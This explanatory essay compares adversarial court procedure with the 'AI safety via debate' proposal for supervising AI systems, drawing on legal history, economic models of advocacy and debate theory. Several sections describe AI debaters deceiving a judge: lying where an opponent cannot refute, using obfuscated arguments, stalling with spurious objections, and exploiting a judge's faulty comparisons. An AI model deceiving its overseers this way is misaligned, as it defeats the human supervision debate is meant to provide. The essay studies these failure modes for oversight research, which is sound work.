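# Adversarial legal procedure as a precedent for AI debate

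## What are adversarial procedure, inquisitorial procedure and AI debate?

Courts have two main ways of establishing disputed facts. In adversarial procedure, the opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a largely passive court decides between them. In inquisitorial procedure, the court or another official gathers the evidence, and the judge leads the questioning. English-speaking countries mostly use adversarial procedure and continental Europe leans towards inquisitorial procedure, although no country uses either in pure form. In law, the factfinder is whoever decides the disputed facts, whether a judge, a panel or a jury. Most factfinders, including most professional judges, are lay factfinders, meaning they have no training in the technical subject in dispute.

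In AI debate, as in adversarial procedure, two sides argue before a judge. The sides are AI systems, each rewarded for winning, and the judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. The 2018 paper "AI safety via debate" proposed debate as a way for a judge to supervise systems that know far more than the judge does. Lawyers and their experts have argued before less informed judges for centuries, so the courts have a long record of how such contests go.

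### A bridge collapse in an American or English court

In an invented case, a footbridge falls into a river eleven years after it opened, and the town that owns it sues the engineering firm that designed it. The town claims the firm made the steel hangers too thin. The firm answers that the hangers were thick enough, and that the town let the drains clog until salt water corroded through the steel.

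After the two sides have exchanged these claims in writing, they begin discovery, the stage before trial at which each party can compel the other to hand over evidence. The town demands the design calculations and the firm's internal emails, and the firm demands the inspection logs and the maintenance budget. In the United States the lawyers also question each other's witnesses under oath. The judge customarily has little contact with this process and so cannot signal which points matter. The lawyers respond by investigating everything that could possibly arise, as the German comparative lawyer Kötz (2003) observes in *Civil Justice Systems in Europe and the United States*. Discovery on this scale is distinctively American, and English courts allow much less of it.

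Each side also needs an engineer. Timmerbeil (2003), in *The Role of Expert Witnesses in German and U.S. Civil Litigation*, follows an invented medical claim through both countries' courts, and his account also applies to the bridge. Suppose engineers have two methods for estimating how fast corrosion weakens a hanger. The majority method points to bad design, and a respectable minority method points to bad maintenance. The town will hire an engineer who uses the majority method, and the firm will hire one who uses the minority method. These engineers are party experts, which means each is chosen and paid by one side. Each then rehearses with that side's lawyer, above all for cross-examination, when a witness is questioned by the side that did not call them.

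At the trial, the town's lawyer presents the town's witnesses and the firm's lawyer cross-examines them, then the roles reverse. In the United States, a jury may decide the case. In England, Kötz notes, juries have almost disappeared from civil cases outside disputes about reputation such as libel, and a judge decides alone. The jury still explains why the procedure takes this form. Twelve citizens cannot be called back every few weeks for a year, so the trial has to run continuously. The lawyers must prepare heavily beforehand because they cannot go back for more evidence once it has begun. An American jury typically announces who won without giving reasons, while an English judge explains the decision.

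The standard of proof is how sure the factfinder must be. In an American or English civil case, the town wins if its account is more likely than not to be true. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

### The same collapse in a German court

In Germany the town files a claim that sets out its facts in detail and names the witnesses and documents that support each one. The firm replies in the same way, and the judge reads the case file that builds up. Kötz describes a series of conferences before the judge, some only minutes long, that continue until the case is ready to be decided. There is no American-style discovery and no single continuous trial.

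This gives the judge a good deal of control over how the case proceeds. If the firm also argues that the town sued too late, the judge can take that point first and, if the firm is right, never hear an engineer. Otherwise the judge issues an order listing the disputed facts and the witnesses to be heard on each. When the town's maintenance foreman appears, the judge asks for his name and occupation and invites him to tell what he knows in his own words. The judge then asks questions to test and clarify his account, pausing now and then to dictate a summary for the record. The lawyers question him last, and usually briefly, because the judge will have asked most of the necessary questions and a lawyer who repeats them at length may seem to imply that the court did not question the witness properly.

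The court also chooses the engineer, after consulting the parties. The European e-Justice Portal's *Taking of evidence*, an official guide to German civil procedure, explains that a report commissioned by one party can serve as expert evidence only in exceptional cases and with both parties' consent. A court-appointed expert has no client to please, but if the engineer happens to have learned the majority method, the judge hears about the minority method only through objections from the firm's lawyers, who are not engineers.

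Finally the judge writes a reasoned judgment, and applies a stricter standard of proof than an American jury would. According to the e-Justice Portal, even a high degree of probability does not suffice. The judge needs a practical certainty that silences remaining doubts without ruling them out entirely. So a factfinder who thinks it 60 per cent likely that thin hangers brought the bridge down should find for the town in Ohio and against it in Hamburg, on identical evidence. (Courts do not state such percentages, but the difference in the rules is real.)

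If someone had died on the bridge, a criminal case might have followed, and in criminal cases continental courts come closer to the inquisitorial model. In France, an investigating judge handles the most serious and complex criminal cases, a small minority of the total, and must look for evidence on both sides. The comparative lawyer Damaska explained in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) that all witnesses in a continental criminal trial belong to the court rather than to the prosecution or defence. The presiding judge works from a file that summarises what each witness is likely to know, because nobody can question a witness usefully without some idea of the case.

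### Who gathers and who presents

The bridge case shows why the two labels fit real courts badly. Kötz thinks it downright wrong to call German civil procedure inquisitorial. The parties investigate, choose which facts to allege and name the witnesses. If the firm doesn't contest one of the town's allegations, the judge has to accept it, however doubtful it looks. The judge may order an inspection or appoint an expert unasked, but may not set out to investigate the facts. In criminal cases the court can search for what German lawyers call the material truth. According to the European e-Justice Portal, courts also establish the facts on their own initiative in guardianship and inheritance cases and in some family matters, such as child custody. In *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems*, Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) also reject the inquisitorial label for continental civil courts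 generally. They argue that the labels mix up choosing and gathering the facts, which the parties do nearly everywhere in civil cases, with taking the evidence in court, where the judge's role differs a great deal. They also see the systems converging. American judges now manage complex cases actively, and Italy's 2022 civil procedure reform added adversarial features to the stage before evidence-taking.

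Who collects the evidence seems to matter more than who questions the witnesses, and Damaska judged the gap to be very large. A single official agency usually gives the court everything it finds, while rival parties are often reluctant to share what they have found. He guessed that the non-adversarial court ends up with somewhat more information in total, though that information might be less reliable. Any study that varies only who speaks in the courtroom therefore tests the smaller part of the difference between the two procedures. In AI debate, the same two systems search for the arguments and present them, so both activities are partisan.

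### How lawyers came to run the criminal trial

Nobody designed the lawyer-run criminal trial to find the truth. The legal historian Langbein recounts in *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial* that for centuries English law forbade people accused of felony (serious crimes) to have counsel, and lawyers seldom appeared for the prosecution either. The accused had to answer the charges in person. The jurist William Hawkins defended the ban in the eighteenth century, arguing that a plain and honest defence required no skill. Trials were quick. According to Langbein's *Understanding the Short History of Plea Bargaining*, London's main criminal court, the Old Bailey, heard between twelve and twenty felony cases a day until well into the eighteenth century, and no common-law trial lasted longer than a day until 1794.

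The change took about a century, from the 1690s to the 1780s. Parliament allowed people accused of treason to have counsel in 1696, after a run of trials in which the judges had openly favoured the Crown. In the 1730s, judges began to let defence lawyers question witnesses in felony trials too, in response to lying accusers. Thief-takers collected rewards for convictions, and accomplices had inducements to testify for the Crown. Larson (2023) stresses that judges admitted defence lawyers only piecemeal, and argues that American jurisdictions had pioneered the practice in the first decades of the eighteenth century. Parliament did not entitle every English felony defendant to a full defence by counsel until 1836. By then the trial had largely changed from an occasion for the accused to speak into one for defence counsel to test the prosecution's case.

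English judges turned to partisan lawyers to address one problem, which was witnesses testifying in exchange for money or leniency. This practice may have worked well against that problem, but its long survival is weak evidence that it is better for finding facts than the alternatives.

### Fuller's defence and Frank's attack

The best-known modern defence of the arrangement, by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, is that it helps keep the factfinder from judging too soon. People tend to fit what they do not yet fully know into a familiar pattern. A judge who has to lead the questioning is especially prone to this, because asking sensible questions about the bridge requires a theory of why it collapsed. A judge whose file opens with photographs of rust will probably start with the theory that the town neglected its drains, and will then take in answers that fit the theory more easily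 than answers that conflict with it. Advocates relieve the factfinder of the need for an early theory. Each theory has an advocate paid to defend it until the evidence is in, so the factfinder can wait until then to choose between them.

Damaska, who knew both systems firsthand, accepted that this is a real advantage of adversarial procedure. He added that continental judges usually know about the danger, and that their awareness reduces it but does not remove it.

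Jerome Frank, an American judge, by contrast criticized adversarial procedure in *Courts on Trial* (1949). He called the prevailing view of trials the "fight theory" and traced it to the origin of trials as substitutes for private brawls. In Frank's view, which Kötz quotes, the fight frequently blocks the discovery of vital evidence or leads lawyers to present vital testimony in a distorted way.

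Damaska's article describes some of the mechanisms, which operate even when every lawyer behaves ethically. If a subcontractor welded the hangers badly, but both the firm that hired him and the town that approved him would rather leave him out, nobody calls him as a witness. Witnesses who rehearse with a lawyer tend to fill gaps in their memory with whatever suits the lawyer's theory, and may later mistake the additions for real memories. Cross-examination can make a truthful witness look unreliable as easily as it can a lying one. Jurors generally can't ask a question at the moment when the answer would clear things up.

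Kötz has served as an expert in both kinds of court, on German law in London and on foreign law in Germany. In London he felt tempted to join his client's team by concealing doubts, overstating the strong points, and easing his conscience with the thought that the other side had an expert too. He also wonders if anyone in business, deciding whether to build a new plant, would gather the information they needed by putting informants through a common-law trial.

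Fuller and Frank can both be right, since Fuller's argument is about how open the factfinder's mind stays and Frank's is about the quality of the evidence the factfinder receives. A procedure might keep the factfinder's mind open for longer but also provide worse evidence. Which effect is larger, and in what sort of case, is an empirical question. Damaska concluded that one can make impressive speculative arguments for either side without getting any closer to an answer.

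### The debate game of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then working at the AI company OpenAI, proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. They distinguished tasks by how much help a person can give a system in training. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. There are other tasks that a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, and their example is making a simulated robot do a backflip. In the hardest tasks, the person cannot even tell a good answer from a bad one, because the answer is too complicated or its flaw too subtle. A second system could be trained to point out flaws, but the person may be unable to judge an alleged flaw either, and would then need someone to point out flaws in the criticism. This exchange of objections, carried to its limit, is a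 debate.

The game has five steps:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be identical.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which system wins. The instruction might be to pick whichever said the most useful true thing.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to maximise its own chance of winning.

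Debates are needed mainly for training. Afterwards a user can simply ask for the answer and stop at the second step.

The paper illustrates the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali is ahead because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply down to a point that the judge can check, without listing everything else that bears on the choice, such as beaches or the weather in February. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a master's move but can see who has won once two masters have played the game out. In the bridge example, the hope would be that two systems with thousands of pages of engineering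 data end up disagreeing about one measurement on one hanger.

Debate depends on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. "AI safety via debate" makes this its central claim and supports it with an analogy from the theory of computation, but treats whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. The paper also reports a small experiment. The judge was an image-recognition program that had learned to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels. When those pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate version, two players saw the whole image, one argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The true digit won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to name the false digit at the start, and 74.4 per cent when the liar could change it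 during the game. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because neither player could fake a pixel. The experiment corresponds to a trial in which every exhibit is known to be genuine and the advocates can mislead only by choosing which exhibits to show.

Irving and colleagues also listed reasons to worry. Human judges may cling to what they already believe or fail to follow the argument. If one debater is much stronger than the other, it may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Trial lawyers would recognise all of these problems. Unlike lawyers, the debaters may choose which side to argue, but Irving and colleagues still thought legal argument a useful analogy, because in court experts explain the details of a dispute to judges or juries who have no knowledge of the field. They wrote that knowing when legal arguments succeed or fail to reach the truth would help in designing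 debates between machines.

### What it means for a court to be accurate

Reaching the truth is an imprecise goal because, as Damaska points out, a single judgment mixes several kinds of finding. How thick the hangers were is a fact about the outside world. Whether the town's inspector knew about the blocked drains is a fact about someone's mind, which a court has to infer. Whether the town's upkeep fell below a reasonable standard is an evaluation, and calling it true means only that it fits the legal rules. Comparisons of accuracy make most sense for the first kind, but even then real cases are hard to use because researchers seldom have an independent record of what happened to compare with the verdict.

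Where such a record does exist, we can count all of a procedure's errors or only its false convictions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 defendants are guilty. One procedure acquits 20 of the guilty and convicts 20 of the innocent, which makes 40 errors. Another acquits 100 of the guilty and convicts 5 of the innocent, which makes 105. The first is more accurate overall, but the second convicts a quarter as many innocent people. Damaska warns against confusing these two measures. A procedure that counteracts a judge's readiness to believe in guilt will reduce false convictions, but it won't necessarily get more cases right.

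The standard of proof determines how false convictions are traded off against false acquittals. Let *p* be the factfinder's probability that the accused is guilty, and count a false conviction as *k* times as bad as a false acquittal. Evidence about courts cannot settle what *k* should be. Convicting has an expected harm of *k*(1 − *p*) and acquitting has an expected harm of *p*, so convicting is better only when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the ordinary American and English civil standard. This threshold also produces the fewest total errors when the factfinder's probabilities are sound. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taking *k* as ten puts the threshold at about 91 per cent.

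Courts serve ends besides accuracy. Freedman argues in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* that the American adversary system is primarily a set of rights that protect the dignity of the individual, and only secondarily a way to settle disputes. Kötz observes that a civil judge sometimes has to decide on evidence that everyone knows is incomplete, and still does justice between the parties by deciding according to that evidence and the law. Disputes have to end, and the losing side and the public have to be willing to live with the result. A society might therefore reasonably keep a procedure that finds facts somewhat less well than its rival, as Damaska allowed, if people trust it more or it protects them better against the state.

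## Why would self-interested advocates reveal the truth?

Damaska doubted that argument alone could show whether partisans or officials find facts better. Economists have since made the arguments more exact by modeling the trial as a game in which each party does whatever helps it most and a judge decides based on what the parties present. These models show which assumptions are needed to conclude that advocates will reveal the truth. They don't measure how accurate real courts are, and laboratory tests bear on that more directly.

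### Evidence that a party can hide but not forge

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Milgrom and Roberts assume that parties can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Under this assumption, the firm in the bridge case could withhold a laboratory report but could not falsify its figures.

Under this assumption, a shrewd judge may not need a second party. Suppose a laboratory graded the hangers from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), and the judge knows that the firm has the grade and wants to look blameless. A firm with a 5 will produce it. A firm that produces nothing therefore has a 4 at best, so a firm with a 4 gains by producing it too, and so on down the scale until silence can only mean a 1. The judge learns the grade whatever it is. This works only if the judge knows that the grade exists and what the firm wants, and draws the right conclusion from silence.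 A judge who inferred nothing from silence would learn only the good grades.

Opposed interests can make up for a judge who lacks this sophistication. Suppose the town and the firm both hold all the evidence, and the judge believes the evidence presented without wondering what is missing. If the judge is about to award more than the full evidence would justify, the firm can present all of it to lower the award. If the award is about to be too low, the town can do the same. The only award that neither side can improve on is the one that the full evidence supports. Milgrom and Roberts note that competition alone does not guarantee this result when the judge is naive, because the parties' interests must be sufficiently opposed. They are not sufficiently opposed in the case of Damaska's subcontractor, whom both sides would rather leave out.

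Opposed interests can lead advocates to reveal the truth even when they start with no evidence. In Ravindran and Cui's *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), each side designs tests, and the judge sees the results however they come out. The sides' preferences are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss. For most such preferences, the judge ends up learning everything. If there are only two possibilities, such as a sound design and a faulty one, this happens as long as the sides care how much the judge learns. Without the zero-sum assumption, competition does not always add information, as Gentzkow and Kamenica point out in *Competition in Persuasion* (2011).

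Real parties do not know everything, and the judge often can't tell whether a silent party is hiding something or has found nothing. Even so, Shin (1997) shows in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* that hearing the parties is strictly better than having the arbitrator investigate, when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. Shin attributes this to increasing returns from the parties' information, where each improvement is worth more than the one before. The arbitrator's own information has no similar increasing returns.

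A simplified example, not Shin's own, illustrates this. Suppose one old test report decides the bridge dispute and is equally likely to favour either side. An arbitrator who searches for the report finds it 60 per cent of the time and otherwise has to guess, and so is wrong in 20 per cent of cases. If the parties search instead, the firm finds the report 90 per cent of the time and the town 30 per cent, which also averages 60 per cent. Each party produces the report only if it helps their side. When neither produces it, the arbitrator should rule against the firm, because the firm would probably have found and produced a report that helped it. That ruling is wrong only when the report favours the firm and the firm missed it, which happens in 5 per cent of cases.

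The improvement depends on the arbitrator knowing which side's silence is stronger evidence. An arbitrator who got this backwards, and ruled against the town whenever neither side spoke, would be wrong 35 per cent of the time. The improvement also depends on one side being more likely than the other to find the report. If each found it 60 per cent of the time, the error rate in this simplified version would be 20 per cent, the same as when the arbitrator searches alone.

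### Paying people to search

Shin takes each side's knowledge as given. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who would make the effort to gather evidence. In their model, an investigator's pay can depend on the court's decision but not on the investigator's effort, and evidence for one side cancels evidence for the other.

Suppose that looking for evidence of bad design costs $10,000 in effort and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, that looking for evidence of bad maintenance costs the same and succeeds as often, and that the court hires one investigator to do both. If the investigator finds evidence on both sides, the findings cancel and the court leaves things as they were, just as it would if the investigator had not searched at all. The court therefore cannot reward a thorough search that ends in a draw without also rewarding idleness, so it has to pay a bonus only when the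 decision moves in one direction or the other.

An investigator who searches for evidence on one side moves the decision 40 per cent of the time. Searching on both sides raises this to 48 per cent, which is how often the investigator finds exactly one of the two pieces. Because the second search adds only 8 percentage points, the investigator will spend another $10,000 on it only if the bonus is at least $125,000. At that bonus, the court pays an average of $60,000 for $20,000 worth of work. If each search succeeded half the time, the second would add nothing, and no bonus would make it worthwhile for the investigator.

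Hiring two advocates is much cheaper. Each earns a bonus only if the decision goes their way, which happens 24 per cent of the time when both search. A bonus of about $41,700 covers an advocate's effort, and the court pays an average of $20,000 for the same two searches.

This is probably the best economic argument for partisanship, and it explains why anybody would look hard for evidence on both sides, which Fuller's defence does not. But an advocate who earns money by winning also has a reason to hide whatever helps the opponent. The case for using advocates instead of an official is also weaker when the official's superiors can read the file and see how thorough the search was, because the official's pay and promotion then need not depend on the decision alone.

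Dewatripont and Tirole also assume that the decision-maker can commit in advance to payments that depend on the outcome, an assumption that Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) single out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*. A civil court has little power to do this, because the dispute determines the stakes. Kartik and colleagues find that without such payments, opposed experts may each search less for information because the other is searching, and a decision-maker can sometimes do better by consulting only one.

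### When a party can lie at a price

Nobody in these models can tell an outright lie, but Emons and Fluet's *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs* lets parties lie at a cost. Both parties know the true damages, and the cost of a false claim rises with the square of its distance from the truth, because false documents get harder to produce and experts charge more as the claim gets further from the truth.

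If the unit of money is $100,000 and the judge hears only the town, the town overstates its loss by $100,000 and spends $50,000 making the claim look plausible. It gains nothing, because the judge expects the exaggeration and subtracts it. But the town can't stop exaggerating, because the judge would subtract $100,000 from an honest claim too. Emons and Fluet note, with some surprise, that the town exaggerates exactly as much as it would if the judge believed every word.

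When both sides testify, the judge averages their claims, so exaggeration moves the award only half as far. Each side now distorts its claim by $50,000, at a cost of $12,500. Total spending on distortion falls from $50,000 to $25,000, so hearing the second side is worthwhile if the basic cost of its presentation is below $25,000. Accuracy doesn't change, because the judge works out the true figure whether one side testifies or both. If the parties speak in turn, they may even stop lying, because an exaggerated opening would provoke an exaggerated reply.

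Those results assume that the judge can order the parties to testify. In a second model, from *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009), each party may stay silent, and the two never both testify. If the true loss is close to what the judge already expects, neither side finds testifying worth the expense, and the judge awards the expected amount, which is slightly wrong. If the loss is well above or below that amount, only the side it favours testifies.

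They compare this with a procedure in which the judge decides whom to hear, which they call inquisitorial even though the parties still supply all the evidence. The inquisitorial procedure does better when errors matter very little or a great deal, because the judge can hear nobody in the first case and insist on testimony in the second. In between, letting the parties decide can be better, since they tend to speak up in the unusual cases where speaking is worth the money.

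### Questioning the other side's witness

The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". There has been little theory to support or contradict him. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) offer some, and find that whether he is right depends on what happens after cross-examination.

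In one model, a case contains either one piece of evidence or two. The first is suggestive, and the second, if it exists, is decisive. Either party may find the evidence by spending money, and neither can forge it. If nobody produces any evidence, the plaintiff loses. If the plaintiff shows only the suggestive piece and the defendant offers nothing against it, the judge must consider whether the plaintiff is hiding the decisive one. Cross-examination tests for this concealment, but imperfectly, because harsher questioning trips up more plaintiffs who are hiding something and also more who are not.

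The defendant's lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail under questioning as often as possible, so the lawyer makes the questions as harsh as they can be while a failure would still persuade the judge. In a numerical example from Fluet and Lanzi, these questions trip up 85 per cent of the plaintiffs who are hiding evidence and 44 per cent of the honest ones.

At that point a failed cross-examination leaves the judge exactly balanced between the two sides, so a ruling for the defendant is no more likely to be right than a ruling for the plaintiff. For any given evidence, the questioning turns some mistakes in the plaintiff's favour into mistakes in the defendant's favour without reducing the total. Both sides also gather less evidence, the plaintiff because winning has become less likely and the defendant because they can use questions in place of evidence. In the same example, the plaintiff's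 chance of uncovering the evidence drops from 86 to 79 per cent and the defendant's from 50 to 31, and decisions get worse overall.

Redirect examination, in which the witness's own side asks further questions, repairs much of the damage done by cross-examination. It helps some dishonest plaintiffs as well as honest ones, but the help to honest ones matters more. With both cross-examination and redirect, the judge makes as few errors as the plaintiff's evidence and the limits of questioning allow. The judge's own questions can take the place of redirect. The plaintiff still has less reason to search for evidence than in a trial without cross-examination, so the net effect depends on whether better questioning outweighs having less evidence.

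These results hold whether or not the cross-examiner is willing to suggest concealment while knowing there was none. However, the model assumes that witnesses answer truthfully, and it covers only cross-examination used to expose missing evidence. It therefore does not cover witnesses who invent testimony, as the thief-takers' accomplices did at the Old Bailey.

### Two extremes or a neutral average

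Even after an honest and complete search, the court must decide how to use the evidence. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treat adversarial and inquisitorial procedure as two ways of estimating a number. In the adversarial version, each party presents the item most favourable to its side, and the court bases its estimate on those two extremes. In an idealised inquisitorial version, a neutral official averages all the evidence. They find that neither procedure is always better.

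This example illustrates their idea, but the numbers are not theirs. Ten instruments measure how much the hangers have corroded, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both sides have all ten readings. The town presents the lowest, the firm presents the highest, and the court takes the midpoint of the two. A neutral official would instead average all ten.

Suppose first that each reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the right answer is 0.5. Both methods are correct on average, but they differ in variance, which measures how widely their estimates scatter. The midpoint of the two extremes has a variance of 1/(2 × 11 × 12), or about 0.0038, while the average of all ten readings has a variance of 1/120, or about 0.0083. The court therefore gets a more accurate estimate, on average, from two partisans who each show it one carefully chosen reading than from an impartial official who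 uses all ten.

If the readings instead follow a bell-shaped (normal) curve with the same spread, the average still has a variance of 0.0083, but the variance of the midpoint rises to about 0.0155, so the official's estimate is much more accurate. The flat distribution has hard limits at 0 and 1, and its extreme readings mark those limits quite precisely. A bell-shaped curve has long tails, so its extreme readings are often flukes, and a court that relies on them is using the two least typical readings.

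Measurements of a physical quantity often follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which would favour the neutral average in disputes like the bridge case. But the comparison assumes that the official and the parties have the same ten readings. If partisans search harder, as Dewatripont and Tirole would predict, they would bring more readings to court. The comparison also assumes that the two parties have equal resources. If one side can collect many more readings than its opponent, the midpoint can shift towards that side.

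The two sides often share the same evidence and disagree only about what it means, as the engineers do over corrosion. *Adversarial decision-making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) studies a court that has to choose between two such interpretations. If the court can always tell which one fits the evidence better, each side has to offer the best-fitting interpretation, because the opponent could beat any slanted one with a slightly less slanted one. A court of laymen could then reach the best interpretation without being able to construct it, which is what supporters of AI debate hope for.

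If the court sometimes misjudges the fit, however, a party can gain by slanting its interpretation. Moving away from the evidence lowers its chance of winning but raises what it collects if it wins. The two sides need not slant equally, and Froeb and colleagues show that the decisions are biased towards the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias shrinks as the court gets better at comparing interpretations or as evidence accumulates. So the result that looks most encouraging for lay factfinders depends on their ability to compare experts reliably, which is a separate empirical question.

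### Why a lie should lose in AI debate

The theory of AI debate starts instead from computational complexity theory, which classifies questions by the resources a computer needs to answer them. Irving and colleagues used it to make precise their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In a simplified model, a program called H replaces the human judge and can carry out only quick checks. On its own, H can answer only questions that are easy to compute. With a helper who proposes an answer, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a large number has a factor within a certain range. Complexity theorists call the first class P and the second NP.

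An opponent extends this reach further. Suppose one debater wants H to accept a claim about question *q*, the other wants H to reject it, and they take turns. Writing ∃ for "there exists" and ∀ for "for all", the claim holds up under perfect play if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

is true. In words, there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is an answer to that reply, and so on until H runs its quick check and accepts. The debater defending the claim needs only one good statement at each turn, but each has to survive every possible reply. If the formula is true, the defender can always win. If it is false, the opponent can.

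Irving and colleagues proved that a debate with perfect play before a quick judge can answer any question in a very large class called PSPACE. This class contains every question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. ("Moderate" means that the memory grows only as a power of the question's length.) By a textbook theorem, any question in PSPACE can be rewritten as an alternating formula of moderate length with an easy check at the end. The turns in a debate correspond to the alternations in that formula, so the proof takes only a few lines.

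Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are actually 172. The opponent asks for the count in each half of the range, and the two figures have to add up to 173. Since the true counts are 97 and 75, at least one of the debater's figures must be false. The opponent picks a false one, and the debater has to split that range the same way. After ten halvings, one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime to see that the debater's claim about it is false. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, which nobody could check one by one, a hundred halvings would be enough.

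A complete justification for 172 would be a tree with 1,024 tips, one for each number checked. The judge needs to follow only one path from the trunk to a tip, because the opponent chooses the branch at each fork and, wanting the claim to fail, would choose branches that lead to where it is false. If a very strong opponent can't find a place where the claim is false, there probably isn't one. A weak opponent's failure would be much weaker evidence. Long step-by-step arguments can work the same way if a debater states where the argument stands halfway through and the opponent chooses which half to attack.

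The pattern requires that a debater lose for abandoning a line of argument or for having a single point refuted, even if the debater's other points were good. Irving and colleagues foresee trouble with this when people judge, because a judge who hears one moving argument and one weak one may go on believing the moving one after the opponent has shown the weak one to be misleading. They also call the mathematical treatment an analogy, since no practical training method will produce perfect play.

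### Debates that end too early

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study what happens when the judge stops a debate after a fixed number of rounds. In their simplified game, each debater reveals one true fact per round, and the judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores that a partisan selected it.

If the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, the debate leads to the correct answer, because either debater can reveal everything relevant without the other's help. Milgrom and Roberts used the same reasoning to reach their result about the naive judge. But if the answer depends on even one more fact, the error can be the maximum possible.

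This game works badly for several kinds of question, and trial lawyers would probably find all the problems familiar. Suppose the question is whether all forty hangers were sound, and the judge starts out thinking each is as likely to be bad as good. The honest debater has to show forty sound hangers, while the liar only has to avoid showing any. If the answer depends on whether a total is odd or even, each new fact can reverse it, so the judge has no basis for an answer until the last fact is in. A liar can also keep raising alarming points that each take the honest side one or more turns to explain away, until the judge stops listening.

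The forty hangers are not a counterexample to the argument about primes, because the two cases differ in what the debaters may say. If the honest debater can claim that every hanger was sound, the liar has to name a bad one, and the judge looks at only that hanger. Kovařík and Carey's game doesn't allow such general claims, and they suggest that being able to make them, and to hold an opponent to them, is critical for debate to work. The same mechanism made lying harder in the handwritten-digits experiment when the liar had to name a digit at the start.

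They also identify a kind of question that debate handles well, in which each fact is an independent reason for or against. The judge can add up the reasons, the debaters present their strongest ones first, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The remaining error comes from reasons that neither side had time to present. Any debate can therefore be checked by reversing the order of the speakers. If the outcome changes much, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

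### An honest debater with ordinary powers

The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest debater with ordinary power might know the right answer but be unable to work out the winning replies. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem would take, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. When human judgements are consistent, the number needed does not grow with the length of the task.

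One debater writes out its full reasoning, the opponent points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method also uses cross-examination, which here means questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate, so a liar has to keep its story consistent without knowing what the other copies have said. Courtroom cross-examination cannot work this way because human witnesses cannot be copied.

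The theory also allows for people disagreeing with each other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a debater reviewing the research on caffeine and students' learning. The debater leaves out one study as badly flawed, and has to state how likely a person is to agree that it is, say 75 per cent. If the opponent objects, human raters look at that study. The debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 per cent and loses otherwise. The method needs few human judgements only when small shifts in those judgements cannot add up to a different final answer. The more sensitive the answer is to such shifts, the more judgements the raters have to make.

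Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge several remaining gaps. Somebody with enough time must be able to check the full working, which rules out some of the questions that made the PSPACE result impressive. If the working is too long to check, the honest side may face an obfuscated argument, which contains an error it cannot feasibly locate. The debaters must also predict human judgement very accurately. If people are consistently wrong about certain steps, the method does not correct them.

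### Where the conditions agree and where they part

Both bodies of theory depend on the advocates having opposed interests. If two AI systems both did better by avoiding a topic, they would avoid it, just as the town and the firm would both leave out the subcontractor. Training that makes one system's win the other's loss is meant to prevent this, so AI debaters' interests should be opposed more reliably than litigants' are, at least within a single debate.

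Both also require the side with the truth to be able to find the decisive point and present it in time, and the judge to interpret it correctly. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the judge can be naive about motives only because the evidence is genuine. Irving and colleagues likewise say that debate works only if debaters cannot lie about the material they reveal from a document or an image. In the mathematics of debate, the final check is always correct, but Froeb and colleagues show how quickly partisans exploit a judge who makes faulty comparisons.

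The theories differ most in what they assume each party knows. In Shin's model a party may hide what it knows, in Dewatripont and Tirole's somebody has to be paid to search for evidence, and in Fluet and Lanzi's both difficulties arise. Where parties can hide evidence, the judge's skill lies largely in deciding what to infer from their silence. The basic debate theorems remove these difficulties by assuming that both debaters see everything, so the judge only has to check the last step and need not guess what either debater is withholding. If AI systems had to search for evidence, the economists' concern about weak incentives would apply again. Developers have one advantage over a court here, because they can set the rewards in advance, as Dewatripont and Tirole's argument requires.

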